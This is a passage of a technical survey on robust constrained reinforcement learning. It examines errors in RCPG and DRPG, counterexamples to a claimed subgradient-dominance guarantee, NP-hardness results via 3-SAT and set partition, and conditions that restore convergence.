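For step 2, RCPG uses a 1-norm ball of radius $\psi$, so the adversary can move at most $\psi/2$ in probability from some next states to others. The program sorts the next states by value, adds $\psi/2$ to the probability of the worst one, and takes the same amount from the best one, moving on to the next best if the best one's probability reaches zero. For example, if the next states have values 10, 6 and 1 and nominal probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, setting $\psi=0.4$ changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and lowers the expected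 value from 7.9 to 6.1.

The radius comes from data. With $n$ observed transitions for a state-action pair, Russel and colleagues use

$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\delta$ sets the confidence level. Because of the factor $2^S$, the ball grows quickly with the number of states. With 100 states, 10 actions and the 100 samples per pair that they used in their experiment, the adversary could move more than 60% of the probability in every next-state distribution.

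Step 2 also needs a value for every possible next state before the trajectory is finished. Bossens (2023) points out in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that these values must therefore come from a table or a separately trained network. If the estimate wrongly ranks a state last, the probability of moving to that state suddenly rises for every state-action pair. Bossens gives these sudden changes as one reason to train an adversary gradually instead.

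The 2020 listing of the algorithm contains a sign error. It chooses the distribution with the lowest expected cost, which is the best case, and then changes the policy to raise the cost. Both steps would be correct if the costs were rewards, but then the multiplier would move in the wrong direction. *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and colleagues, 2021) corrected this by treating costs as negative rewards throughout.

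### One kernel for two worst cases

The derivation has a more serious problem. It starts correctly, with one worst-case kernel for the reward and another for the constraint, but then replaces both with a single kernel, chosen for whichever signal matters more to the designer. Russel and colleagues justify this by noting that rewards and constraint costs come from the same trajectory in reality. But the one real kernel is unknown, and a robustly feasible policy has to meet the constraint under every kernel in the set.

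In the two-state example from the previous section, the reward is lowest at $p=0.25$ and the constraint return is lowest at $p=0.75$. With a threshold of 0.2, a robustly feasible policy must take $a_1$ in state $s_0$ at least 89% of the time. If RCPG uses the kernel that is worst for the reward, it accepts any policy that takes $a_1$ at least 30% of the time. At 30%, the lowest constraint return over the set is about 0.07. Using the kernel that is worst for the constraint avoids this failure, but the reward estimate is then too high. For the policy that always takes $a_1$, it is 1.78 instead of 1.45.

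The 2021 paper notes that the two worst-case kernels are distinct but keeps the single kernel. It claims that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy. The theorem assumes that, for each fixed multiplier, the policy updates converge to the same point from any start, and that this point varies continuously with the multiplier. The two-state example violates this assumption. Under any single kernel the reward return and the constraint return add up to 2, so the policy that maximises the Lagrangian always takes $a_0$ when $\lambda<1$ and always takes $a_1$ when $\lambda>1$, with a jump at $\lambda=1$. Russel and colleagues rely on the theorem of Paternain and colleagues for the size of the duality gap, but that theorem covers only a single kernel.

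The small experiment in the 2020 paper compared an ordinary policy gradient, a robust version without a constraint, and RCPG on an inventory problem, in which the agent orders stock to meet random demand. The ordinary method had a slightly higher expected return than the two robust ones, and RCPG had a higher one than the robust version without a constraint. This last result is odd because a constraint cannot raise the best achievable worst-case return. Either the training had not found the best policies, or the ranking by expected return differed from the ranking by worst-case return. Russel and colleagues reported no constraint returns, so the experiment does not show whether RCPG met its constraint under changed dynamics.

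### A robust critic for continuous control

Sorting next states is only possible if there are few of them. A walking robot has a continuous state, and its simulator is a physics program with no table of probabilities. For such problems, *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) used a small number of simulators as the uncertainty set. It built on an unconstrained method that *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) had tested on nine simulated control tasks.

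These are actor-critic algorithms, in which one neural network, the critic, estimates action values and another, the actor, is the policy. The agent always acts in the nominal simulator. After each action, the program also computes the next state that the same action would have produced from the same state in each of the other simulators. It stores all of these next states in a memory called a replay buffer.

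One critic estimates the reward value and another the constraint cost. The reward critic's target is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the worst stored next state. The cost critic's target uses the next state with the highest expected future cost. Unlike in RCPG, reward and cost therefore each have their own worst case. The program then subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost value from the reward value, and the actor learns from the result exactly as in the non-robust algorithm. In D4PG, one of the two base algorithms, the actor shifts its action in the direction that increases the estimated value. In DMPO, the other, it samples several actions in a state and makes those with higher estimated values more likely.

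This shortcut takes the worst of several sampled next states, whereas the robust Bellman equation takes the worst of several expected values. The two are equal if the simulators are deterministic, but with random transitions the shortcut is too pessimistic. In the two-state example, suppose one simulator uses $p=0.25$ and the other $p=0.75$. Both samples land in the rewarding state $s_0$ with probability $0.25\times0.75$, or about 0.19, so the reward critic learns as if $p$ were 0.19, which is outside the set. The critic also allows a different simulator to be the worst one at every step, as in the dynamic formulation.

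Mankowitz and colleagues tested six tasks with a swinging pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. They trained with three values of one physical parameter, such as pole masses of 0.1 (the nominal value), 0.2 and 0.5, and tested with nine or ten other values. The table gives averages over all tasks and test values. The highest possible return was 1,000. Overshoot is the amount by which the average cost exceeded its limit.

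| Robust to changes in | Return, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Constraint only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Making both critics robust cut the overshoot by almost half. It also raised the return by about 150 with DMPO and about 60 with D4PG, though the D4PG gain was smaller than the spread of the results. The policies still broke their constraints on average, but this does not refute the method, because many test values lay outside the training range, including all those for the walker's torso length and the four-legged robot's shin length. A version that averaged the reward over the simulators instead of taking the worst case did nearly as well (a return of 723 and an overshoot of 0.12 with D4PG), but tended to do worse when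 the changes were large.

On the walker with altered thigh length, by contrast, costs stayed well below the limit, which Mankowitz and colleagues took as a sign that the robust versions may be overly conservative. The multiplier also stayed above zero, although the policy met its constraint in the nominal simulator. They explained that the agent gets only single next states from the other simulators, not whole trajectories, so it does not necessarily learn to meet the constraint in them.

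### Does an ordinary update improve the robust return?

Wang and colleagues object that both algorithms combine "robust policy evaluation" with "non-robust vanilla policy improvement", which may not produce a better policy. They argue that an update does not follow the gradient of the robust return if it ignores how the worst-case kernel changes with the policy. Ma and colleagues repeat the argument, and *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that "there are mistakes in the gradient derivation" of RCPG.

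The derivation skips a step by dropping the derivatives of the transition probabilities. The proof for a fixed kernel also drops them, but here the kernel depends on $\theta$. Danskin's theorem, a general result on the derivative of a minimum, can be used to check whether the missing term matters.

Let $F(\theta)$ be the robust return and let $P^*$ be a worst-case kernel for the current parameters $\theta_0$. For any other $\theta$, the robust return is at most $J(\theta,P^*)$, because $P^*$ is one of the kernels in the set. At $\theta_0$ the two are equal. The graph of $J(\theta,P^*)$ therefore lies on or above the graph of $F$ and touches it at $\theta_0$. If $F$ has a gradient there, the two gradients must be the same, since otherwise the graphs would cross. Danskin's theorem guarantees that $F$ has a gradient if the uncertainty set is compact, the return is smooth in the parameters, and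 only one kernel attains the minimum. Then

$$\nabla_\theta F=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_{P^*}(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q_{P^*}(s,a).$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient with $P^*$ held fixed. The kernel changes with the policy, but near a minimum a small change in the kernel has no first-order effect on the return. The terms that RCPG drops may be nonzero for a single trajectory, but they cancel on average. An ordinary update is therefore not wrong merely because the kernel depends on the policy.

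The formula requires the visitation distribution and the action values to belong to the same kernel, which must minimise the return of the signal being differentiated. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) likewise defines the robust gradient as the ordinary gradient evaluated at the worst-case model. RCPG draws its next states from its worst-case kernel, so given accurate values it visits the right states for the signal that determined the kernel, but it uses the wrong kernel for the other signal. (As in many practical methods, its listing omits a factor $\gamma^t$ from the policy step, which gives late visits too much weight.) In the method of Mankowitz and colleagues, each critic has its own worst case, but the states on which the actor learns all come from the nominal simulator.

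### The size of the error in the two-state example

The policy that always takes $a_1$ in the two-state example shows how much these errors matter. Only the choice in $s_0$ affects the return, so each gradient is a single number, the change in return per unit increase in the probability of $a_1$. With a discount factor of 0.5, the gradient equals twice the visitation of $s_0$ times the difference in value between $a_1$ and $a_0$.

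Under $p=0.25$, the worst case for the reward, the value of $a_1$ is $16/11$ and that of $a_0$ is $19/11$. The agent spends $8/11$ of its discounted time in $s_0$, so the reward gradient is $2\cdot\tfrac{8}{11}\cdot(-\tfrac{3}{11})$, or about $-0.397$. Under $p=0.75$, the worst case for the constraint, the value of $a_1$ is $2/9$ and that of $a_0$ is $1/9$. The agent spends $8/9$ of its discounted time in $s_0$, so the constraint gradient is about $0.198$.

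In the nominal simulator, the agent spends $4/5$ of its time in $s_0$. Using this figure multiplies the reward gradient by $\tfrac45\div\tfrac{8}{11}=1.1$ and the constraint gradient by $\tfrac45\div\tfrac89=0.9$, so the weight of the reward relative to the constraint increases by a factor of $11/9$. The last column of the table gives the multiplier at which the two gradients cancel. With a larger multiplier, the update makes $a_1$ more likely, which helps satisfy the constraint.

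| Source of visitation and action values | Reward gradient | Constraint gradient | Multiplier at balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each signal's own worst-case kernel (correct) | −0.397 | 0.198 | 2.01 |
| Nominal visitation, worst-case action values | −0.436 | 0.178 | 2.45 |
| Reward's worst-case kernel for both (RCPG) | −0.397 | 0.397 | 1 |
| Constraint's worst-case kernel for both (RCPG) | −0.198 | 0.198 | 1 |

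The second row idealises the method of Mankowitz and colleagues, whose replay buffer also holds states visited by earlier policies. None of the errors comes from the worst-case kernel changing with the policy, because in this example 0.25 and 0.75 are the worst cases for every policy that uses $a_1$ at all.

With a multiplier of 2.2, the correct gradient favours $a_1$, but the update with nominal visitation favours $a_0$. If it lowers the probability of $a_1$ from 100% to 90%, the robust reward return plus 2.2 times the robust constraint return falls from 1.943 to 1.940. Robust evaluation followed by an ordinary update has made the objective worse, as Wang and colleagues warned. (Going all the way to $a_0$ would raise the sum to 2, but the constraint return would then be zero.)

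In a problem this small, a rising multiplier can compensate for the mismatch between nominal and worst-case visitation. If the policy keeps violating its constraint, $\lambda$ also passes 2.45 and the update reverses direction. In a larger problem, the mismatch differs from state to state, so no single multiplier can correct it everywhere.

### When the ordinary update is sound

The objection is much weaker without a constraint. Suppose the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, the robust action values are exact, and the program can change the policy in each state separately. If the new policy puts more weight on actions with higher robust values in every state, then applying its robust Bellman equation once to the old values cannot lower any of them. Further rounds cannot lower them either, and the values converge to the new policy's robust values. The new policy is therefore at least as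 good as the old one, regardless of how often the agent visited each state in training.

Neural networks break one of these conditions, because changing the policy in one state also changes it in others. For example, a drone might use a single parameter, the probability of flying fast, in both calm air and gusts. According to the worst-case action values, flying fast is worth 1 more than flying slowly in calm air and 2 less in gusts. If the drone meets gusts 20% of the time in the simulator, the sum of these differences, weighted by how often each condition occurs, is $0.8-0.4=0.4$, so the update makes it fly fast more often. But under the worst-case kernel the drone is in gusts half the time, so the sum is $0.5-1=-0.5$ and flying fast more often lowers the robust return.

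The remaining condition in Danskin's theorem is that the worst-case kernel is unique. If several kernels tie, the robust return can have a kink. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the general statement for costs, where the worst case is a maximum. A set of subgradients replaces the gradient, and it consists of the ordinary policy gradients under all the tied kernels and every weighted average of those gradients.

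The drone with two days of test flights has such a tie in its s-rectangular set. If it flies direct half the time, kernels A and B are equally bad at base, and the robust constraint return is 5.40. Following the gradient under A would make the drone fly direct less often from base, and following the gradient under B would make it do so more often. Either change lowers the robust constraint return, to 5.33 if the share at base becomes 40% and to 5.20 if it becomes 60%. The correct subgradient is an average of the two gradients, with weight ¼ on A and ¾ on B, and it is zero at base. In this case the tie occurs at the best choice for base, but ties can also create poor local optima.

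Ties do less harm in RCPG and in the method of Mankowitz and colleagues because both take a separate worst case for each state-action pair. All the distributions that tie for a pair give it the same robust action value, so the choice among them does not change how actions rank for any one signal.

The problem of sampling from the nominal simulator can also be fixed for some uncertainty sets. For $p$-norm balls, Kumar and colleagues show that the worst-case kernel differs from the nominal one by a rank-one matrix. In the (s,a)-rectangular case, the adversary shifts probability between next states in the same pattern for every state-action pair, and only the size of the shift varies. This structure lets a program compute the worst-case visitation from the nominal kernel. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and accuracy $\varepsilon$, they calculate that a gradient takes on the order of $S^2A\log(1/\varepsilon)$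 operations, the same as without robustness, compared with $S^4A\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when a general convex solver finds the worst case. The speedup relies on the same simplification as the $p$-norm formula in the previous section, which lets some transition probabilities become negative.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an equivalent formula for rectangular sets that keeps the nominal visitation and adds a correction term. For the policy that always takes $a_1$, the correction is about 0.040 for the reward gradient and 0.020 for the constraint gradient.

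## Double-loop robust policy gradient and its disproved guarantee

A correct gradient of the robust return shows which small changes improve a policy, but a series of such changes could still end at a policy that every small change makes worse, even though a quite different policy is much better. In 2023, Wang, Ho and Petrik claimed that this cannot happen in problems without constraints, whatever the shape of the uncertainty set. Kitamura and colleagues disproved the claim in April 2026 using a three-state example with two kernels.

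The methods in these papers minimise the robust cost of a policy, $\Phi(\pi)=\max_{P\in\mathcal{U}}J(\pi,P)$, so in this section the worst-case kernel is the one with the highest cost.

### The two loops

The algorithm of Wang, Ho and Petrik, Double-Loop Robust Policy Gradient (DRPG), works on a table of action probabilities with one row for each state. Each round has two parts:

1. The inner loop searches for a kernel $P_t$ under which the cost of the current policy $\pi_t$ is within a tolerance $\epsilon_t$ of its robust cost.
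2. The outer loop keeps $P_t$ fixed and takes one ordinary gradient step of size $\alpha$:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(\pi_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\pi J(\pi_t,P_t)\big).$$

After the step, a row may contain negative numbers or no longer add up to 1, so the projection replaces it with the nearest probability distribution. For example, if there are two actions whose gradient entries differ by 0.4 and the step size is 0.1, the update moves 0.02 of probability from the higher-cost action to the lower-cost one, or less if a probability reaches 0 or 1 first. Later rounds can be worse than earlier ones, so the program returns the policy with the lowest robust cost it has computed.

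In every round, the tolerance must shrink to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Early policies are usually poor, so computing their worst case exactly would waste time, but if the errors stay large, the policies can start to cycle. With $\gamma=0.9$, the tolerance falls to 1% of its first value after 44 rounds. An inner loop that iterates the robust Bellman equation needs about one more iteration per round to meet the shrinking tolerance. For gradient steps on the kernel, the bound that Wang, Ho and Petrik prove on the number of steps grows faster, by about 23% per round.

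The method's main attraction is that its outer loop works with any inner loop that finds a worst-case kernel. For example, an engineer with two simulators can evaluate the policy in both and follow the gradient from the worse one. The set containing the two simulators' kernels is not in general rectangular, so the robust Bellman equation does not apply to it.

### The claimed guarantee

Wang, Ho and Petrik claimed that DRPG comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible robust cost after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds. They assumed only that the uncertainty set is compact, that the agent has some chance of starting in every state, and that the inner loop meets its tolerances.

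The first half of the proof shows that the policies approach a stationary point, where no small change lowers the robust cost to first order. Because the robust cost can have kinks, a small slope cannot be used to measure progress. The slope of $|x|$, for example, is $-1$ or $1$ however close $x$ gets to the minimum. The proof therefore uses the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of the robust cost. Its value at a policy $\pi$ is the minimum, over all policies $\pi'$, of the robust cost of $\pi'$ plus a penalty proportional to the squared distance from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. If the envelope has a small gradient at $\pi$, some policy close to $\pi$ is nearly stationary. After $T$ rounds, the smallest envelope gradient is at most of order $T^{-1/4}$, which explains the fourth power in the claim.

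The second half has to show that a stationary policy is also a good one. Kitamura and colleagues state the property this requires, subgradient dominance, as

$$\Phi(\pi)-\Phi(\pi^\star)\le D\,G(\pi),\qquad G(\pi)=\min_{g\in\partial\Phi(\pi)}\ \max_{\pi'}\ \sum_{s,a}\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi'(a|s)\big)\,g(s,a).$$

Here $\pi^\star$ is the best policy, $D$ is a constant and $\partial\Phi(\pi)$ is the set of subgradients at $\pi$. For each subgradient, the inner maximum is the largest decrease in cost, to first order, from any change of policy. $G$ is the smallest of these maxima. At a stationary policy $G$ is zero, so the inequality implies that no policy is better.

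With a single kernel, the property holds with $D=1/((1-\gamma)\min_s\mu(s))$, where $\mu$ is the starting distribution. The difference in cost between $\pi$ and $\pi^\star$ is a sum over states of how much $\pi^\star$ gains in each state, weighted by how often $\pi^\star$ visits it. The gradient contains the same gains, weighted by how often $\pi$ visits each state. Since $\pi$ spends at least a share $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$ of its discounted time in state $s$, the two weights differ by a factor of at most $D$, so any gain available to the best policy also appears in the gradient.

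With several kernels, this argument applies to each one separately. But when kernels tie for the worst case, averages of their gradients are also subgradients, and an average can be zero in directions where the individual gradients are not.

### A local minimum at five times the lowest cost

In the example of Kitamura and colleagues, the states are $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_+$. Each step in $s_+$ costs 1 and the other states cost nothing. The agent starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with probability 0.45 each and in $s_+$ with probability 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. All transitions are deterministic, and the uncertainty set contains only these two kernels:

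| Kernel | $s_1$, action $a_1$ | $s_1$, action $a_2$ | $s_2$, action $a_1$ | $s_2$, action $a_2$ | $s_+$, either action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P_1$ | to $s_1$ | to $s_+$ | to $s_1$ | to $s_2$ | to $s_2$ |
| $P_2$ | to $s_2$ | to $s_1$ | to $s_2$ | to $s_+$ | to $s_1$ |

The policy that always takes $a_1$ never enters $s_+$ under either kernel. Its cost of 0.1 comes only from runs that start in $s_+$, which no policy can avoid. The policy that always takes $a_2$ has a cost of 0.505. Under $P_1$, an agent that starts in $s_1$ goes directly to $s_+$, which adds a discounted cost of 0.9, and then moves to $s_2$ and stays there. The total is therefore $0.45\times0.9+0.1=0.505$. By symmetry, the total is the same under $P_2$.

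Suppose a policy that always takes $a_2$ shifts a little probability to $a_1$. Under $P_1$, the effect depends on the state:

- In $s_1$, taking $a_1$ once delays the visit to $s_+$ by a step and lowers its cost from 0.9 to 0.81. But the agent is in $s_1$ only at the start, with probability 0.45, so the cost falls at a rate of just $0.45\times0.09$, or about 0.04, per unit of probability shifted.
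- In $s_2$, $a_2$ keeps the agent there at no cost, while $a_1$ takes it to $s_1$ and from there to $s_+$, at a cost of 0.81. The agent spends about 9.05 of its 10 discounted steps in $s_2$, so the cost rises at a rate of 7.33.

Under $P_2$ the two states swap roles. If $x$ is the probability shifted in $s_1$ and $y$ the probability shifted in $s_2$, the costs change by approximately

$$P_1:\ -0.04x+7.33y,\qquad P_2:\ 7.33x-0.04y.$$

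The robust cost rises by the larger of these two numbers. Their average is $3.64(x+y)$, which is positive for any shift, so the larger one is also positive and always taking $a_2$ is a strict local minimum. Shifting probability in $s_1$ lowers the cost under $P_1$ but raises it by much more under $P_2$. In $s_2$, the roles of $P_1$ and $P_2$ are swapped.

A large change in one state does not help either. A policy that takes $a_1$ in $s_1$ and $a_2$ in $s_2$ costs 0.1 under $P_1$, but under $P_2$ it goes round from $s_1$ to $s_2$ to $s_+$ and back, at a cost of 3.21. Both states have to switch, and even when they switch together the cost first rises steeply:

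| Probability of $a_1$ in both states | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust cost | 0.505 | 1.11 | 1.94 | 0.81 | 0.1 |

If DRPG starts from the policy that always takes $a_2$, the two kernels are equally bad. Suppose the inner loop returns $P_1$ and the step size is 0.01. The update raises the probability of $a_1$ in $s_1$ to about 0.0002 and leaves $s_2$ unchanged, which makes $P_2$ the worse kernel. The next update reverses the change in $s_1$ and makes an equally small change in $s_2$, so $P_1$ becomes the worse kernel. Kitamura and colleagues prove that for every sufficiently small step size $\alpha$, no action probability moves more than $3\alpha$ from its starting value.

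The example meets all the conditions of the 2023 theorem. At the trapped policy, $G$ is zero while the gap to the best policy is 0.405, so no constant $D$ can satisfy the inequality. A run that starts close to the best policy reaches it, and a few random restarts would probably be enough in a problem this small, but the theorem was supposed to make restarts unnecessary.

### Where the proofs went wrong

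The 2023 proof correctly bounds the gap by a weighted average over the worst-case kernels. The term for each kernel $P_k$ is the inner product of the negative gradient $-\nabla J(\pi,P_k)$ and the difference $\bar\pi_k-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\bar\pi_k$ is the policy with the largest predicted decrease under $P_k$. To restate this bound with a single subgradient, the proof needs one difference that works for all kernels. The three-state example has no such difference, because $P_1$ requires changing the policy at $s_1$ and $P_2$ requires changing it at $s_2$.

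Wang, Ho and Petrik replaced every entry of every difference with the largest entry in any of them. This would give an upper bound if the other vector had no negative entries. But costs are never negative here, so the gradient has no negative entries, and the other vector, the negative gradient, has no positive ones. Raising the entries of the first vector therefore lowers the product, which gives a lower bound instead. For the trapped policy in the example, the claimed inequality would make the gap of 0.405 smaller than a negative number.

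Kitamura had made the same claim with other co-authors in a 2025 paper on constrained problems, and that proof contains a different error. It treats the smallest predicted decrease among the individual gradients as equal to the smallest among all their weighted averages. At the trapped policy, the predicted decrease is about 0.04 for each kernel's gradient but zero for their equal-weight average. An erratum to the 2025 paper acknowledged that both proofs were wrong, but nobody had yet shown that the claim itself was false.

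Kitamura and colleagues report that the mirror-descent successor to DRPG also relied on the property, as did *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, whose noisy search for a worst-case kernel was discussed above. They suggest that the error could persist because the theorems did not seem to conflict with the best-known hardness result for robust MDPs. That result concerns evaluating a policy, and the theorems assumed that an exact worst-case kernel was available.

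### Two more problems with two kernels

Li had published a robust MDP with a suboptimal strict local minimum in November 2025, five months before the three-state example. It also has just two kernels. The agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, and the cost depends on both choices:

| First choice | Second choice 0 | Second choice 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |

Between the two choices the agent is in one of two rooms. Under one kernel, choosing 0 leads to room 0 and choosing 1 leads to room 1, and under the other kernel the rooms are swapped. A policy that depends only on the current state can use the room, but the room alone does not determine which first choice was made. Li shows by symmetry that, for any given first choice, such a policy can do no better than behave the same way in both rooms.

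If the first choice is 1 with probability $q$, always choosing 1 next has robust cost $q$, and always choosing 0 next has robust cost $1-2q$. The lowest robust cost for a given $q$ is the smaller of the two. It rises from 0 at $q=0$ to $1/3$ at $q=1/3$, then falls to $-1$ at $q=1$. An algorithm that starts by choosing 0 and then 1 therefore has a barrier of higher-cost policies between it and the best policy, which chooses 1 and then 0. With a single known kernel, the room would reveal the first choice, so the best cost would be $-q$ and there would be no barrier.

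Li's agent always starts in the same state, a case the 2023 theorem excludes. This difference is minor, because giving every other state a very small starting probability changes the costs only slightly and leaves a suboptimal local minimum in place.

Li's other construction proves the earlier hardness result for deterministic policies. The agent chooses between two actions once for each number in a list of positive numbers. Under the first kernel, taking the first action adds the number to the cost, and under the second kernel, taking the second action does. Every deterministic policy splits the list into two groups, and its robust cost is the larger of the two sums. For the list 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, the lowest robust cost is 15, because $7+8=4+5+6$. In general, the lowest robust cost is half the total exactly when the list can be split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a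 split exists is the set partition problem, which is NP-complete, so finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard.

This construction does not extend to randomised policies, because tossing a fair coin for each number gives an expected cost of half the total under both kernels. This is the best possible value, and finding the policy requires no search.

### Hard to optimise although easy to evaluate

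Kitamura and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can escape local minima in every case when the set of kernels is finite, even if it may use randomised policies and only has to come close to the best one. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of setting true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list is true. A clause names three variables with a required value for each, such as "$x_1$ is true or $x_2$ is false or $x_5$ is true", and is true if at least one variable has its required value.

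The robust MDP has one kernel for each clause. Under a clause's kernel, the agent moves from the start to a state for that clause and picks one of the clause's three variables. It then moves to a state for that variable and chooses true or false. If that value satisfies the clause, the agent stays in a zero-cost state forever. Otherwise it incurs a cost of 1 at every later step. The variable's state is the same whichever clause led there, so a policy must assign each variable one value for all clauses.

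If some assignment makes all clauses true, the policy that follows it has zero cost under every kernel. If none does, rounding any policy, randomised or not, to the likelier value of each variable gives an assignment that makes at least one clause false. Under that clause's kernel, the policy makes the wrong choice with probability at least one half whichever of the three variables is picked, so its cost is at least $0.5\,\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ this is 3.645, half of the highest possible cost of 7.29. An algorithm that always came closer than 3.645 to the best robust cost could therefore decide every 3-SAT problem.

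Evaluating a policy in this MDP takes one system of linear equations per clause, and exact subgradients are equally easy to compute. The difficulty is entirely in finding the policy, unlike in the Hamiltonian cycle construction above. Projected subgradient steps therefore cannot always reach a near-optimal policy in a polynomial number of rounds unless P = NP. The agent in this construction starts in one state, but Kitamura and colleagues note that the result still holds, for a somewhat smaller error, if the agent has a small chance of starting elsewhere. A variant with an (s,a)-rectangular set and several cost functions shows that deciding whether a robust constrained problem has any feasible policy is NP-hard.

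The number of kernels grows with the number of clauses, so the result does not settle how hard the problem is for randomised policies and only two kernels. It also does not show that the search takes exponential time. If P and NP differ, which is unproved, NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms, but not slower algorithms that still take less than exponential time.

### Two conditions that restore the guarantee

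The trap in the three-state example exists because the two worst-case kernels call for incompatible changes. Kitamura and colleagues prove subgradient dominance, with the same constant $D$ as for a single kernel, under either of two conditions that exclude such conflicts:

- Every policy has only one worst-case kernel.
- Every policy has a robust action-value function. This means that one of its worst-case kernels gives action values at least as high as those of all the others, for every state and action at once.

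The proof begins with a policy $\pi$ that has several worst-case kernels. Under each of them, $\pi$ has cost exactly $\Phi(\pi)$, and the best policy $\pi^\star$ has cost at most $\Phi(\pi^\star)$. The gap in robust cost is therefore no larger than the gap under any one of these kernels, which the single-kernel argument bounds by the decrease predicted from that kernel's gradient. The difficult step is again extending the bound from individual gradients to their averages.

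If there is only one worst-case kernel, all the subgradients use the same visitation distribution, and the single-kernel argument still applies. Several cost functions may tie, but for a fixed kernel their weighted average is another cost function.

Under the second condition, the agent may start in any state, so in each state all worst-case kernels give $\pi$ the same value. Suppose that in some state an action's robust action value is below this value. The action's value under each worst-case kernel is no higher, so moving probability to it lowers the cost to first order under all of them, and hence under every weighted average. If, for some weighting, no policy change lowers the average cost to first order, then no such action exists and $\pi$ is already optimal.

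Rectangularity has this effect in the three-state example. Suppose the adversary can use $P_1$ in $s_1$ and $P_2$ in $s_2$. Always taking $a_2$ then leads to $s_+$ on every second step, which raises the robust cost of this policy from 0.505 to 4.79. The robust cost of always taking $a_1$ stays at 0.1. Starting from the bad policy, moving probability to $a_1$ in either state now lowers the robust cost, so policy gradient no longer gets stuck there.

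The conditions cover several common kinds of uncertainty:

| Uncertainty | Subgradient dominance |
|---|---|
| Costs only, with known dynamics | Holds: one kernel |
| Dynamics, with a penalty that leaves a single worst case | Holds: one kernel |
| (s,a)-rectangular set | Holds: robust action values |
| r-rectangular set | Holds: robust action values |
| s-rectangular set | Open |
| Finite list of kernels | Fails in general |

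The penalty in the second row increases as the adversary moves away from the nominal model. If the penalty is strong enough and the uncertainty set is convex, the worst-case kernel is unique even without rectangularity. But the resulting policy is optimal for the penalised problem, which gives less weight to large errors in the dynamics than the original problem does.

Under either condition, projected subgradient steps come within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust cost after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ updates, the rate Wang, Ho and Petrik had claimed. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies this bound by 16. For ordinary MDPs the order is $1/\varepsilon$, and nobody knows whether the slower rate for robust MDPs is unavoidable. The full bound also contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{18}$ for a discount factor of 0.9, so it does not indicate how long a real run takes.

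The s-rectangular case matters most for DRPG, since Wang, Ho and Petrik designed the method for such sets. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that subgradient dominance holds there too. They support this with an example that violates both conditions but still has the property. In state $s_0$, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to a state that costs 1 at every step forever. The two kernels assign these effects to opposite actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, either deterministic policy has a robust cost of 9, and choosing each action with equal probability at every step lowers it to 8.18. Under this random policy, both kernels are worst cases and their action values conflict, but the tie does no harm because the policy is already optimal.

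The experiments with DRPG also fit the conjecture. Wang, Ho and Petrik ran it on 50 randomly generated MDPs of each of three sizes and compared the results with the optimum from robust value iteration. The error fell to zero for both (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets. These tests could not have shown that the claim about general sets is false, because every set with a known optimum was rectangular. An engineer working with convex and compact s-rectangular sets does not need a proof of the conjecture, because Grand-Clément shows that robust value iteration and robust policy iteration find an optimal policy.

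### The mirror-descent version

In their 2024 follow-up, Wang, Xu and colleagues kept the two loops but changed the policy step. In each state, the new action probabilities minimise

$$\alpha_t\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a)+B(\pi_s,\pi_{t,s}),$$

where $Q$ contains the action values under the current worst-case kernel and $B$ measures the distance from the old probabilities $\pi_{t,s}$ to the new ones $\pi_s$. If $B$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the update multiplies each probability by $e^{-\alpha_t Q(s,a)}$ and rescales. Half the squared distance gives a projected step as in DRPG, except that it no longer depends on how often the agent visits the state.

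The paper has three convergence theorems for the policy updates, and all three are false as stated. The first covers any compact set and puts the error after $T$ rounds at order $1/T$. Its proof claims that

$$\sum_a Q(s,a)\big(\pi_{t+1}(a|s)-\pi_t(a|s)\big)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_a\big(\pi_{t+1}(a|s)-\pi_t(a|s)\big).$$

The right-hand side is always zero because each set of probabilities adds up to 1. The update is meant to move probability to lower-cost actions, and whenever it does, the left-hand side is negative.

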